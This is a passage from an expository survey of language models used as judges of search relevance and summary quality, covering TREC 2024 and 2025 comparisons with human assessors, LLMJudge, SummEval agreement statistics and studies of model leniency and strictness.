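Nineteen teams, including the organisers, submitted 77 runs. Each run ranked passages from a collection of 113.5 million for 301 queries. The organisers took the queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline and left them as people typed them, as in "how bad did the vietnam war devastate the economy in 1968". The pools contained the top 20 passages of each run. Assessors chose the queries that interested them, and NIST used different procedures for different queries. The model judge was GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt.

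| Procedure | What the assessor does | Queries | Pool per query | Passages the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Grades the whole pool | 27 | 332 | 332 |
| Filtering | Grades what UMBRELA did not mark 0, without seeing its grades | 29 | 305 | 188 |
| Post-editing | Sees the same kind of selection grouped by UMBRELA's grade, and corrects the grades | 30 | 332 | 195 |
| Fully automatic | Nothing | 301 | 360 | 0 |

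The main comparison uses the 27 queries that have full sets of labels from both humans and UMBRELA. The researchers calculated tau in two ways. For the run-level tau, they averaged each run's score over the 27 queries, then compared the ranking based on human labels with the one based on UMBRELA's. For the per-query tau, they ranked the runs separately for each query, calculated a tau for each query, and averaged the results.

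| Measure | Run-level tau | Average per-query tau |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 (the share of all relevant passages that are in the top 100) | 0.929 | 0.829 |

A tau of 0.890 means that the two sets of labels disagree on the order of 5.5% of the pairs of runs, or about 160 of 2,926. On a single query they disagree on about 22% of the pairs. The model's mistakes favour different runs on different queries, so most of them cancel in the average, but fewer cancel when there are fewer queries. When the researchers repeated the comparison on random sets of 18 queries, the mean run-level tau for nDCG@20 was 0.81, and with nine queries it was 0.77. They consider about ten queries enough for a reasonable correlation, although a tau of 0.77 still leaves about one pair in nine in the wrong order. The deeper measures agree better partly because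 most queries had more than 20 relevant passages, so a score based only on the top 20 depends on few labels.

UMBRELA tended to grade more leniently than the human assessors. On average, the assessors gave the lowest grade to 172 passages per query, and UMBRELA gave it to 108. Both called 263 passages perfectly relevant, but UMBRELA also gave that grade to 384 passages that the assessors called only highly relevant. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute this partly to the model drawing inferences that a person would not. Such leniency need not change how systems rank, but it would matter to someone counting the queries that have a perfect answer in the collection.

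Filtering and post-editing, which both combine the model with a human assessor, each reduced the assessor's workload by about 40%. The researchers expected the resulting rankings to be closer than UMBRELA's to the fully manual ranking, but saw no such improvement. They concluded that the extra cost of involving people had no obvious benefit.

The study's design gives this conclusion little support. The three groups of hand-judged queries do not overlap, so a ranking from the 30 post-edited queries differs from the fully manual ranking both in how people made the labels and in which queries they labelled. Two fully manual rankings on different sets of 30 queries would also disagree somewhat, but the study includes no such pair for comparison. UMBRELA's own ranking had an advantage because it used the same 27 queries as the manual ranking it was compared with. The study could therefore have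 missed a modest gain from human correction.

Post-editing may also bias assessors toward the model's grades. Per-query tau between UMBRELA and the assessors' labels was 0.553 in the fully manual condition and 0.718 with post-editing, where the assessors could see the model's grades. The queries differ here too, but the researchers attribute the increase to anchoring. If so, some of the higher agreement comes from assessors keeping grades they would not have chosen themselves, and a study that checked the model against post-edited labels would overrate it. Filtering avoids anchoring because assessors never see the grades. But both procedures lose any relevant passage that the model marks 0, because no assessor reviews it.

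Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace fully manual ones for measuring the effectiveness of runs in evaluations like TREC. They acknowledge an important limitation, which is that they lacked the time and money to have a second assessor judge the same queries. It is therefore unknown whether another person would have agreed with the first assessor more than the model did.

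### The best systems

Clarke and Dietz obtained the data and disputed the conclusion. The 77 runs include some very weak ones, which any sensible set of labels would rank at the bottom. Each pair of a weak run and a good one therefore counts as an agreement and raises tau. But a researcher with a new method needs to know whether it beats the best existing systems, so Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for only the runs that the human labels ranked highest.

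| Runs compared | Tau for nDCG@20 | Pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 2,926 | about 160 (5.5%) |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 1,770 | about 140 (8%) |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 190 | about 46 (24%) |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 105 | about 23 (22%) |

UMBRELA's labels rank about three in four pairs of the top 20 runs in the same order as the human assessors' labels, compared with half by chance. The run ranked first using UMBRELA's labels was fifth using the assessors', and the run ranked first using the assessors' labels was sixth using UMBRELA's.

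One run ranked fifth under the model's labels but 28th under the human assessors' labels. Its makers had built it from model judgments to show that this would happen. It cannot explain the low tau among the top 20 runs, because the human labels place it outside that group.

Clarke and Dietz concede that some of these differences may be noise, since assessors judged only 27 queries by hand and the study gives no error bars. Good systems have similar scores, and an average over 27 queries can easily put two of them in the wrong order, whoever made the labels. Tau would therefore drop among the top 20 even if a second group of assessors had replaced UMBRELA, but there was no such group, so the size of that drop is unknown. Earlier figures for agreement between human label sets, such as the 0.94 that Thomas and colleagues cite, were calculated over full sets of systems and don't measure the drop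 among the top 20.

The re-analysis therefore shows that the headline figure of 0.89 is no evidence that the model is good at ranking the best systems, though it doesn't show that the model is worse at this than a person. Clarke and Dietz think this is enough to decide the question for now, because the burden of proof is on whoever wants to replace the assessors. That seems right for a test collection that other researchers will use for years to claim small improvements. The objection is less convincing when someone has ten prototypes and wants to discard the worst five.

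Human and model labels agreed more closely on the top systems in the Bing researchers' test on the 2004 runs, where the same three ranked highest with both. Those systems predate language models by well over a decade, so they had nothing in common with the model that labeled the results, whereas many of the 2024 systems used language models to rank passages.

### Forty-two sets of labels for the same passages

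The TREC 2024 study tested one model with one prompt. LLMJudge, a challenge held at a workshop the same year, shows how much the choice of model and prompt matters. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) collected 42 sets of labels from eight teams, including nine baselines by the organisers, all for the same 4,423 pairs of query and passage. The passages came from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, and language models had written ten of the 25 queries.

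Across the 42 sets, kappa on the four grades ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, which is low throughout. Tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. The two hardly went together, as a few of the sets show:

| Labels | Kappa | Tau | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | – | – | 2,005 | 1,233 | 808 | 377 |
| UMBRELA with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.90 | 2,335 | 1,231 | 608 | 249 |
| Llama-3 8B, trained on labels from earlier TREC rounds | 0.18 | 0.95 | 2,903 | 852 | 651 | 17 |
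| Llama-3 8B, rating four criteria before the final grade | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1,027 | 751 | 2,213 | 432 |
| Llama-3 8B, with a prompt based on Bing's | 0.19 | 0.94 | 1,115 | 2,092 | 1,216 | 0 |
| Ten nuggets per query, with small models | 0.06 | 0.87 | 2,127 | 893 | 1,044 | 359 |

UMBRELA had the highest kappa of all 42 label sets, but more than half of the others came closer to the human ranking of systems. A small Llama model had the highest tau, although it gave the top grade 17 times and the assessors gave it 377 times. Another small model never gave the top grade and still reached a tau of 0.94. The nugget method used each grade about as often as the assessors did, but mostly on different passages, so its kappa was close to zero. It still ranked only about one in fifteen pairs of systems in the wrong order.

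A free model with 8 billion parameters is therefore enough for anyone who only wants a ranking. But the results also weaken the case for treating a high tau as evidence of good labels. Labels that barely agree with the assessors beyond chance can reach a tau of 0.87, so a tau of 0.89 doesn't show that a model judges relevance as the assessors do. Most of the 42 methods would pass a test that required only a high tau across all the systems, so passing it wouldn't show that a method labels carefully.

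The label counts also show that models are not lenient on every collection. In 2024, UMBRELA was more generous than NIST's assessors. On the LLMJudge passages, the same tool with the same model was stricter, with an average grade of 0.72 against the assessors' 0.90. GPT-3.5 was also stricter than the assessors in the 2023 pilot. The two TREC years used different grade definitions and queries, so a model's leniency or strictness on one collection is a poor guide to how it will grade another.

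### TREC 2025

The 2025 round of the same track used longer requests and stronger judges. Upadhyay and colleagues describe automatic labels from an ensemble of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and two sizes of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model. NIST received 46 runs from 12 groups. Its assessors judged 22 of the 105 requests and had time only for passages from each group's three highest-priority runs.

The overview reports strong agreement between the rankings of runs and more scatter on single requests, as in 2024. It prints every run's score under both kinds of labels, so the swaps can be counted. For nDCG@30, 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs change places, which gives a tau of about 0.92. The top of the table looks better than in the year before:

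| Runs compared | Swapped pairs, 2025 | Tau, 2025 | Tau, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41 of 1,035 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Top 20 | 18 of 190 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Top 15 | 15 of 105 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Top 10 | 11 of 45 | 0.51 | – |

Both rankings have the same two runs in first and second place and the same ten runs in the top ten. The improvement may not be due to the newer models, because the requests, the grading scale, the competing systems and the measure's cut-off all changed between the two years. The 2025 figures are also based on even fewer hand-judged requests.

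Agreement on single passages showed no sign of improving with newer models. In a separate task of the track, groups submitted their own relevance labels on the track's five-grade scale. The best kappa with the assessors was 0.21, for the larger GPT-OSS model at a medium level of reasoning. The same model scored 0.17 with less reasoning and 0.12 with more. GPT-4.1 scored 0.19 in its better attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.15, GPT-5 0.10, and an ensemble entered by the organisers 0.18. These values are not directly comparable with those from LLMJudge, because five grades give more room for disagreement than four.

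The track also scored whole written answers by the nuggets they contained. For 20 of the runs, assessors corrected the list of nuggets and decided which ones each answer fully supported. A second set of scores was fully automatic, with models also choosing the relevant passages from which to extract the nuggets. The automatic scores were higher for all 20 runs, sometimes by more than half. Only 15 of the 190 pairs of runs changed order, but the run that ranked third on the assessors' scores ranked seventh on the automatic ones.

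The model's labels are more reliable for ordering two search runs when the gap between the runs is larger. In the 2025 results, all 41 swaps are between runs whose nDCG@30 under human labels differs by less than 0.03. About 150 pairs of runs are that close, and a little over a quarter of them swapped. Of the 11 swaps in the top ten, ten are among six runs within 0.013 of each other. A developer whose new system leads by 0.10 on a collection like this one could reasonably rely on the model's labels, but would also need human labels, and probably more than 22 requests, to confirm a lead of 0.01.

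## Do models rate summaries as human readers do?

Good model judges agree with experts on whether a summary is faithful to its source almost as well as the experts agree with each other. Judgments of whether a summary contains the right content are harder to test, because experts often disagree about them. When researchers carefully select and train their raters, the raters and models mostly choose the same summaries, though this is partly because of how the raters were selected.

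### Importance and faithfulness

Someone judging a summary has no query to go by, so they must first decide what in the source is important and then check whether the summary states it faithfully.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) includes an example from *SummEval* in which a news article reports that Manchester City wants to sign a 14-year-old footballer from the Belgian club Anderlecht and is discussing compensation. The machine-written summary describes the boy's talent, mentions that Arsenal and Barcelona have noticed him, and ends by saying that he has attracted interest "from Barcelona to Barcelona". It never mentions Manchester City. The summary scored 5 out of 5 for consistency and 3 for relevance. A judge can easily check the consistency score by looking for each statement in the article. The relevance score is harder to defend, because a reader who wanted the news,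 which is missing, would give less, while a reader who wanted to know who the boy is might give more.

Faithfulness has an unclear boundary too. A science journalist who summarises a research paper may explain a term that the paper doesn't define. The explanation is true, but it isn't in the source, so a judge who compares the summary only with the paper will count it as an error.

### The *SummEval* ratings

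Most tests of model judges on summaries use *SummEval*, which contains 1,600 rated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. (Some later papers count 1,700, including *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which lists 17 systems instead of 16.) The usual standard is the experts' scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, which come from a second round of rating. In the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.49. The second round raised the experts' kappa to 0.71.

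Formulas that count shared words did badly on coherence, but some did well on consistency. Fabbri and colleagues found a tau of 0.71 between the experts' ranking of systems on consistency and the ranking by ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word sequences. They also tested the average length of the passages that a summary copies word for word from the article. This measure had a tau of 0.65 with the experts' consistency scores, although it uses no reference summary and checks no facts. Systems that copied more made fewer factual errors, so a formula could rank these systems well without detecting errors. Such a formula would fail on a system that rephrases the article accurately.

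In 2023, *G-EVAL* reported that GPT-4 reached a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries, well above all earlier methods. Spearman's correlation, like tau, compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1, but it usually gives higher values on the same data, so 0.514 is not directly comparable with the figures for ROUGE. The paper also warned that language models used as judges might favour text written by language models. *SummEval* is poorly suited to testing for this bias, because its summaries come from systems published between 2017 and 2019. Its ratings have also been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on them.

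### What the experts agree on

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement on *SummEval* with Krippendorff's alpha. It resembles kappa, but it works for any number of raters and can count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

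| Raters compared | Criterion | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | Consistency | 0.798 |
| Experts with each other | Fluency | 0.588 |
| Experts with each other | Relevance | 0.398 |
| Crowd workers with each other | All four | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Experts with crowd workers | Relevance, the highest of the four | 0.247 |
| Best model judge with experts | Consistency, the highest of the four | 0.726 |

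The crowd workers agreed with each other about relevance more than the experts did. However, their scores had nearly the same distribution for every criterion, so they may have agreed on a general impression of each summary. Checking a model judge against crowd workers could therefore give a very different result from checking it against experts.

The model judges were Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 32 billion, and a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On consistency, the best agreement between a model and the experts was only 0.07 below the experts' agreement with each other. On fluency, agreement between models and experts was very low and sometimes negative, which is worse than chance. The experts agreed moderately well with each other on fluency, so disagreement among them cannot explain this result.

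On relevance, the standard itself is weak. Suppose that the experts share one view of what matters and that each adds random error when scoring. Averaging their scores then removes some of the error. If single experts agree at a level of α, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k experts:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

The average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of about 0.92 for consistency and 0.66 for relevance. Matching the reliability of the consistency average would take about 18 experts per summary for relevance. The highest correlation to expect between a model's ratings and the three-expert average is the square root of that average's reliability. For relevance this is about 0.82, even if the model's ratings matched the experts' shared view exactly, so a moderate correlation on relevance is better than it looks.

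But the experts may want different things from a summary. If one wants to know what happened and another wants the background, their average rating reflects neither view, and adding more experts only measures that average more precisely. A model trained or selected to match the average won't reflect what any particular reader wants. The remedy is to tell both the assessors and the model who the summary is for and what it must contain.

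### Verdicts that change from run to run

Haldar and Hockenmaier also ran each model judge three times with the same prompt and the usual random sampling. One of their tests was SummaC, which has 5,212 test summaries from six datasets, each labelled as consistent or inconsistent with its source. The accuracy in the table is the average of a judge's accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing gives 50%.

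| Judge | Alpha between its own runs | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

With sampling turned off, a judge always gives the same answer, but all three models were slightly less accurate. A majority vote over three runs helped a little. If Qwen3's errors had been independent from run to run, the vote would have raised its accuracy to about 89%. It reached only 80.6%, so most of the errors must have recurred in every run. Averaging can remove only the random part of a judge's error, which is the smaller part. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step did not make them more consistent.

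On *SummEval*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 repeated their own scores fairly reliably for coherence and consistency, but not for fluency. When choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. No human rater in these datasets scored the same item twice under the same conditions, so it is unknown whether people would contradict themselves less often than these models.

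On the SummaC collection, Qwen3 was more accurate overall by majority vote than two checkers that the collection's makers had trained specifically for this task. However, one of those checkers still did best on the dataset that supplied its training examples.

### Which summaries are hard to judge

Two judges can agree on which summaries are good on average and still struggle with different ones. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this with a method from exam grading. They had 17 open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate the *SummEval* summaries, and fitted the same statistical model separately to the human and the machine ratings:

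ln [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

P(c) is the probability of the score c, and P(c + 1) is the probability of the next higher score. θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, and δ is the severity of the criterion, since high scores are harder to get on some criteria than on others. The last term, τ, is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1 and is unrelated to Kendall's tau.

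For example, a summary might have a quality of 1, the criterion a severity of 0, and the step from 4 to 5 a difficulty of 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so a 5 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 4. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. If the lenient rater gives a 5 and the strict rater gives a 4, they may well have the same opinion of the summary.

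The fitted model predicts an expected score for each rating. Cong and colleagues call a summary hard on a criterion when its actual scores are, on average, far from the expected ones. Suppose the model predicts 4.5, 4 and 3.5 for three raters and they give 5, 4 and 1. The differences are 0.5, 0 and 2.5, so the average is 1. A bad summary is not hard in this sense if every rater gives it the low score that the model predicts.

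The Spearman correlation between human and machine estimates of quality was 0.37. Keeping only the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters raised it slightly, to 0.41. Also removing the crowd workers raised it much more, to 0.69.

The correlation for hardness was only 0.09, and it was also 0.09 between the experts and the larger models. People and models also found different criteria hard. The table counts a summary as hard on a criterion if its hardness is above the median for that group of raters.

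| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Consistency was surprisingly the hardest criterion for the judges in this study, since the larger judges in *Rating Roulette* came closest to the experts on it. The judges in this study were much smaller, and checking a summary against its source takes several steps that a small model can get wrong. Scores can also vary widely on individual summaries even when overall agreement is decent. The gap was not limited to the weakest judges, because models with at least 7 billion parameters still differed from the experts by 26 percentage points.

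A simple classifier could partly predict which summaries were easy for people but hard for models. Its most useful clues for consistency included the number of digits and negations in the summary, and its most useful clues for relevance included how much the summary compressed the article. Cong and colleagues suggest sending the summaries that are hard for models to people. But if the classifier were given one such summary and one other, both chosen at random, it would tell correctly which was which only 63% of the time, so it would not save much human work.

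The low correlation for hardness is also difficult to interpret without a human baseline. An average of three experts' deviations is noisy, and two separate groups of experts might not agree well on which summaries are hard either. Cong and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Their evidence that people and models differ is stronger for whole criteria, where each percentage is based on 1,600 summaries.

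### Finding errors in customer service notes

Model judges have also done better than ordinary human annotators on a narrower task. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, describe a system at Airbnb that writes notes on conversations between customers and support staff. GPT-4o and human annotators judged 522 cases on whether the notes covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support agent had promised, and were true to the conversation. An expert auditor supplied the correct answers, and the human judgment was the majority vote of three passes.

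Overall accuracy was between 93% and 97% for both, but accuracy is not very informative here because most notes were fine. F1 is a better measure because it is high only if a judge finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms.

| Question | F1, GPT-4o | F1, human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Agent's promise | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | 0.53 | 0.39 |

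GPT-4o was also about 15 times faster, but the test was small. The published rates for truthfulness are consistent with about 22 untruthful notes, of which GPT-4o found 16 and the annotators 10. GPT-4o also raised 23 false alarms and the annotators 20. For the agent's promise, the rates are consistent with only 12 faulty notes, of which GPT-4o found 7 and the annotators 4. The company was testing a judge for its own product, and one auditor supplied the correct answers.

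The model probably did well partly because of the questions it was asked. Airbnb had already decided what was important in a conversation and written it into guidelines for both the annotators and the model. The model only had to check whether the summary included those things and whether they were true. This removes much of the disagreement that makes relevance hard to score in *SummEval*.

### Model judges on newer summaries

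*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent comparison, compared human-written summaries with those of five current models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5). Its sources were much more varied: Chinese novels, research papers, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, crowd workers ranked the six summaries and scored them from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The five models did the same for 11,499 sources.

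People and models both preferred the human summaries, which beat each model's summaries in 66 to 90% of comparisons when people judged and in 70 to 95% when the models judged. Earlier studies had often found the opposite, perhaps partly because many older reference summaries were poor. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also had 81 people write 120 new summaries without AI tools, in case the models had seen the published ones in training. With these, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly.

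The crowd workers gave human summaries higher scores for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but found GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The model judges showed a similar pattern:

| Summaries by | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.24 | +0.34 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.38 | +0.49 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.42 | +0.41 | +0.06 | −0.18 |
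| Qwen3.5 | +0.31 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.47 | +0.38 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

Each number is the average score the model judges gave the human summaries minus the average they gave the model's summaries. On coherence and conciseness, some differences are positive and others negative, and they average close to zero.

To limit bias, the researchers hid who had written each summary, shuffled the six summaries separately for every source and judge, and left out each model's scores for its own summaries. When they put those scores back in, GPT-5.4's summaries moved from slightly behind the human ones on coherence to 0.13 points ahead. GPT-5.4 supplied only one of the five scores in that average, so it must have rated its own summaries about 0.75 points higher on coherence than the other four judges did. These precautions cannot remove a preference that all five models share, such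 as one for a smooth style common to their own writing. If the models have such a preference, it wasn't strong enough to reverse the overall result.

On individual pairs of summaries, the model judges agreed with the majority of the crowd workers in 72 to 84% of cases, depending on the judge and the criterion. The crowd workers also agreed closely with one another, with an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84 for informativeness, about twice what the *SummEval* experts reached on relevance. But Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had selected the workers for agreement. Candidates had to score 20 samples much as an expert in the field had, and only 167 of 787 passed. The researchers also excluded anyone whose scores later drifted too far from the others'. Each kind of source had one expert, so agreement on what is important partly means agreement with that person. The results show that people can apply a common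 standard and that models come fairly close to it, but readers in general may have other standards.

The study also tested faithfulness directly, using four programs that split a summary into single claims and look for evidence for each one. When the programs could use only the source, human summaries scored higher on four of the five datasets. The exception was news articles about research papers, where the human articles scored 0.69 and the models' averaged 0.74. When the programs could also search the web, the human articles' scores rose, because much of what the journalists had added was true. A developer who treats everything outside the source as an error would therefore wrongly conclude that the models' science articles are more reliable.

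The gap was wider for longer papers. When the researchers split the papers into three groups by length, the model judges rated the human articles 0.18 points higher on informativeness for the shortest papers and 0.54 points higher for the longest. On faithfulness, the lead grew from 0.26 to 0.57. Language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts, which could explain why their summaries got worse. But the judges are the same models and read the same papers. A judge that overlooks the middle of a paper will not penalize a summary for leaving it out, so the real gap on long papers could be larger than the one the judges found. The study does not report how well the judges agreed with people at each length.

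## When a model and an assessor disagree, who is right?

Assessors are sometimes wrong, and people who review disputed cases sometimes side with the model. But an assessor's mistakes affect only the queries that person judged, while a model can repeat the same mistake on every query in a test. Averaging over many queries therefore removes much of the harm from assessors' errors but less of the harm from a model's.

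### Standards of correctness

Suppose someone searches for "how to get rid of a damp patch on a wall" and finds a page that recommends painting over it. The searcher does so and would call the page a good result, but the patch comes back in winter. A trained assessor whose instructions mention trustworthiness might have marked the page down, while most assessors in a group that knows little about damp might have accepted it. Whether the page is relevant depends on whether relevance is defined by the searcher's opinion, the trained assessor's, the majority's, or only the page's effect on the searcher.

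The searcher knows the need best but may not know whether a document's advice works, and Faggioli and colleagues note that the same person's view of relevance changes over time. Microsoft relied on searchers' own judgments when it tested GPT-4 for Bing. TREC usually relies on the person who invented the topic, who knows the need but has no real use for the documents. Soboroff describes this person's label as a prediction that the document would go into a report, but nobody writes the report. A majority vote removes individual mistakes but overrules anyone with an unusual need. A search engine exists for its effect on the user, but that effect is hard to observe and may take months to appear.

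### When people disagree

In 1998, Ellen Voorhees published a TREC experiment with three sets of human judgments. People disagreed about documents, but the ranking of systems hardly changed, and this is the usual reason for not worrying about the choice of assessor. Faggioli and colleagues cite a tau of 0.90 from her work.

*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research that limited this conclusion. Zobel also found that comparisons of systems were often robust, but Bailey and colleagues found that assessors of different quality were not interchangeable, and Carterette and Soboroff showed that systematic errors by assessors can change the ranking of systems even when most labels agree. Disagreement is therefore harmless as long as it doesn't consistently favour certain systems.

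Suppose two systems are compared on 50 queries, each judged by a different person, and each person's quirks shift the difference between the systems' scores by about 0.10 in a random direction. The average difference shifts by only about 0.10/√50, or 0.014. If a model's labels instead favour one system by 0.03 on every query, the error on each query is smaller, but the average shifts by the full 0.03. With 500 queries, the human error would shrink to about 0.004, while the model's would stay at 0.03 and the false lead would be more likely to pass a significance test.

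Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024) report in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that model labels ranked the best systems unfairly and produced a very high rate of false positives, meaning significant differences between systems that human labels did not support.

### Asking a third party

In *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) had five language models relabel 18,284 pairs of a query and a two-minute podcast segment. On the 2020 queries, tau between the system rankings from the models' labels and the official ranking was 0.79 to 0.85, and the top three systems kept their order. On the 2021 queries, with the same podcasts, models and prompt, tau was only 0.41 to 0.62, and the best system fell by four to six places.

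In 2020, the TREC assessor gave a 0 to 234 pairs (2.5%) that all five models gave at least a 2. In 2021, there were 1,014 such pairs (11.4%). The opposite case, in which the assessor gave a 2 or 3 and the models gave a 0, occurred only 11 times in 2020 and 28 times in 2021.

The researchers randomly selected 22 of the 826 pairs on which the assessor and most of the models were three grades apart. Three search experts read TREC's guidelines and judged the pairs independently. Their agreement with the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71 to 0.86, about as high as their agreement with each other (0.67 to 0.82). Their agreement with the TREC assessors was between −0.55 and −0.77, far worse than chance.

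In these cases, the models were right by the standard of a majority of informed people. But the sample contains only extreme disagreements, where one side has probably made a serious mistake. The mistake was usually the assessor's, but the sample is a poor guide to the thousands of ordinary cases and can't establish which ranking of the 2021 systems is better. The researchers suspect that the models favour systems that match the words of the query. With one model's labels, BM25, a standard word-matching formula, rose from 18th place to 9th in 2021, and from 16th to 11th in 2020. Careless assessors and biased models could both have contributed to the low tau.

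### Agreement among models

When five models all contradict an assessor, the strength of that evidence depends on how independent their errors are. If the errors were fully independent and each model wrongly accepted one irrelevant segment in five, all five would accept the same segment in only about three of every 10,000 irrelevant segments (0.2⁵). But Faggioli and colleagues point out that many language models learn from very similar web text, so their errors are probably not independent.

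*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Fröbe and others that found high agreement among models, which could mean that the models share a biased idea of relevance. Similarly, when models graded essays by graduate students writing in a second language, they agreed with each other more than with human graders in almost every comparison (*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, 2025).

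Agreement among models is not always high, though. When Keller and colleagues gave four open models only the queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, kappa among the four was 0.39, and one of them had a kappa of 0.41 with the assessors on the same data. The two figures come from different versions of kappa, so they are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that these models agree with each other much more than with people. Anyone using a panel of models as a tiebreaker should first measure how often its members make the same mistakes.

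### Too generous or too strict

If the podcast models erred, they mostly graded too high. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency, called overrating, in four small open models that graded passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks on a scale of 0 to 3.

| Model | Above the assessor's grade, 2019 | Below it, 2019 | Above it, 2020 | Below it, 2020 |
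|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4 billion parameters | 62% | 8% | 67% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 50% | 12% | 51% | 8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 54% | 10% | 55% | 7% |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 47% | 10% | 45% | 7% |

Most of the errors were mild, in that the models often gave an irrelevant passage a middle grade but rarely the top one. The probabilities the models gave their labels didn't help find the errors. In 2019, Gemma's average probability for its label was 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one.

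Part of the imbalance arises because so many passages had the lowest grade. Keller and colleagues found that assessors had graded 56% of the 2019 passages and 68% of the 2020 passages not relevant, and any wrong grade for these passages is too high. A judge that picked grades at random would therefore overrate passages far more often than it underrated them. The table shows that these models grade badly and that their errors inflate the labels, but it is weaker evidence that they lean towards generosity.

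The models are also much smaller than those researchers usually recommend for judging. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) found that the large open model DeepSeek V3 did about as well as GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt, and that small models did worse. Surface features of a passage, such as its length or the query words it contains, can also lead models to mislabel it.

Other models are stricter than people. With one of Thomas and colleagues' prompts, GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2004 TREC documents not relevant, while the assessors had rejected 33%. The assessors agreed with 94% of its "relevant" labels but only 68% of its "not relevant" ones. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of matching images with text, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed about a third of the pairs that an expert accepted.

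Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found both tendencies on the same Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Relevant articles it accepted | Highly ranked but irrelevant articles it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90–94% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61–72% | 78–80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57–64% | 81–83% |

The small Llama model also accepted about 70% of the highly ranked irrelevant articles, so its high score on relevant ones is little evidence that it can recognize relevance. Saha and colleagues suggest that more capable models are stricter, but they treat GPT-4o-mini as more advanced than the newer GPT-4.1-mini, so their data don't support a trend. Anyone who uses a model as a judge has to measure its strictness with the specific model, prompt and collection.

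### The right label for the wrong reason

A model can also agree with an assessor by accident, for example by accepting a long article because of a paragraph unrelated to the need. Saha and colleagues could check for this because their articles come from INEX, an older search evaluation whose assessors highlighted exactly the relevant text in each article. The researchers gave each model six examples and asked it to extract the relevant text from articles that the assessors had found relevant.

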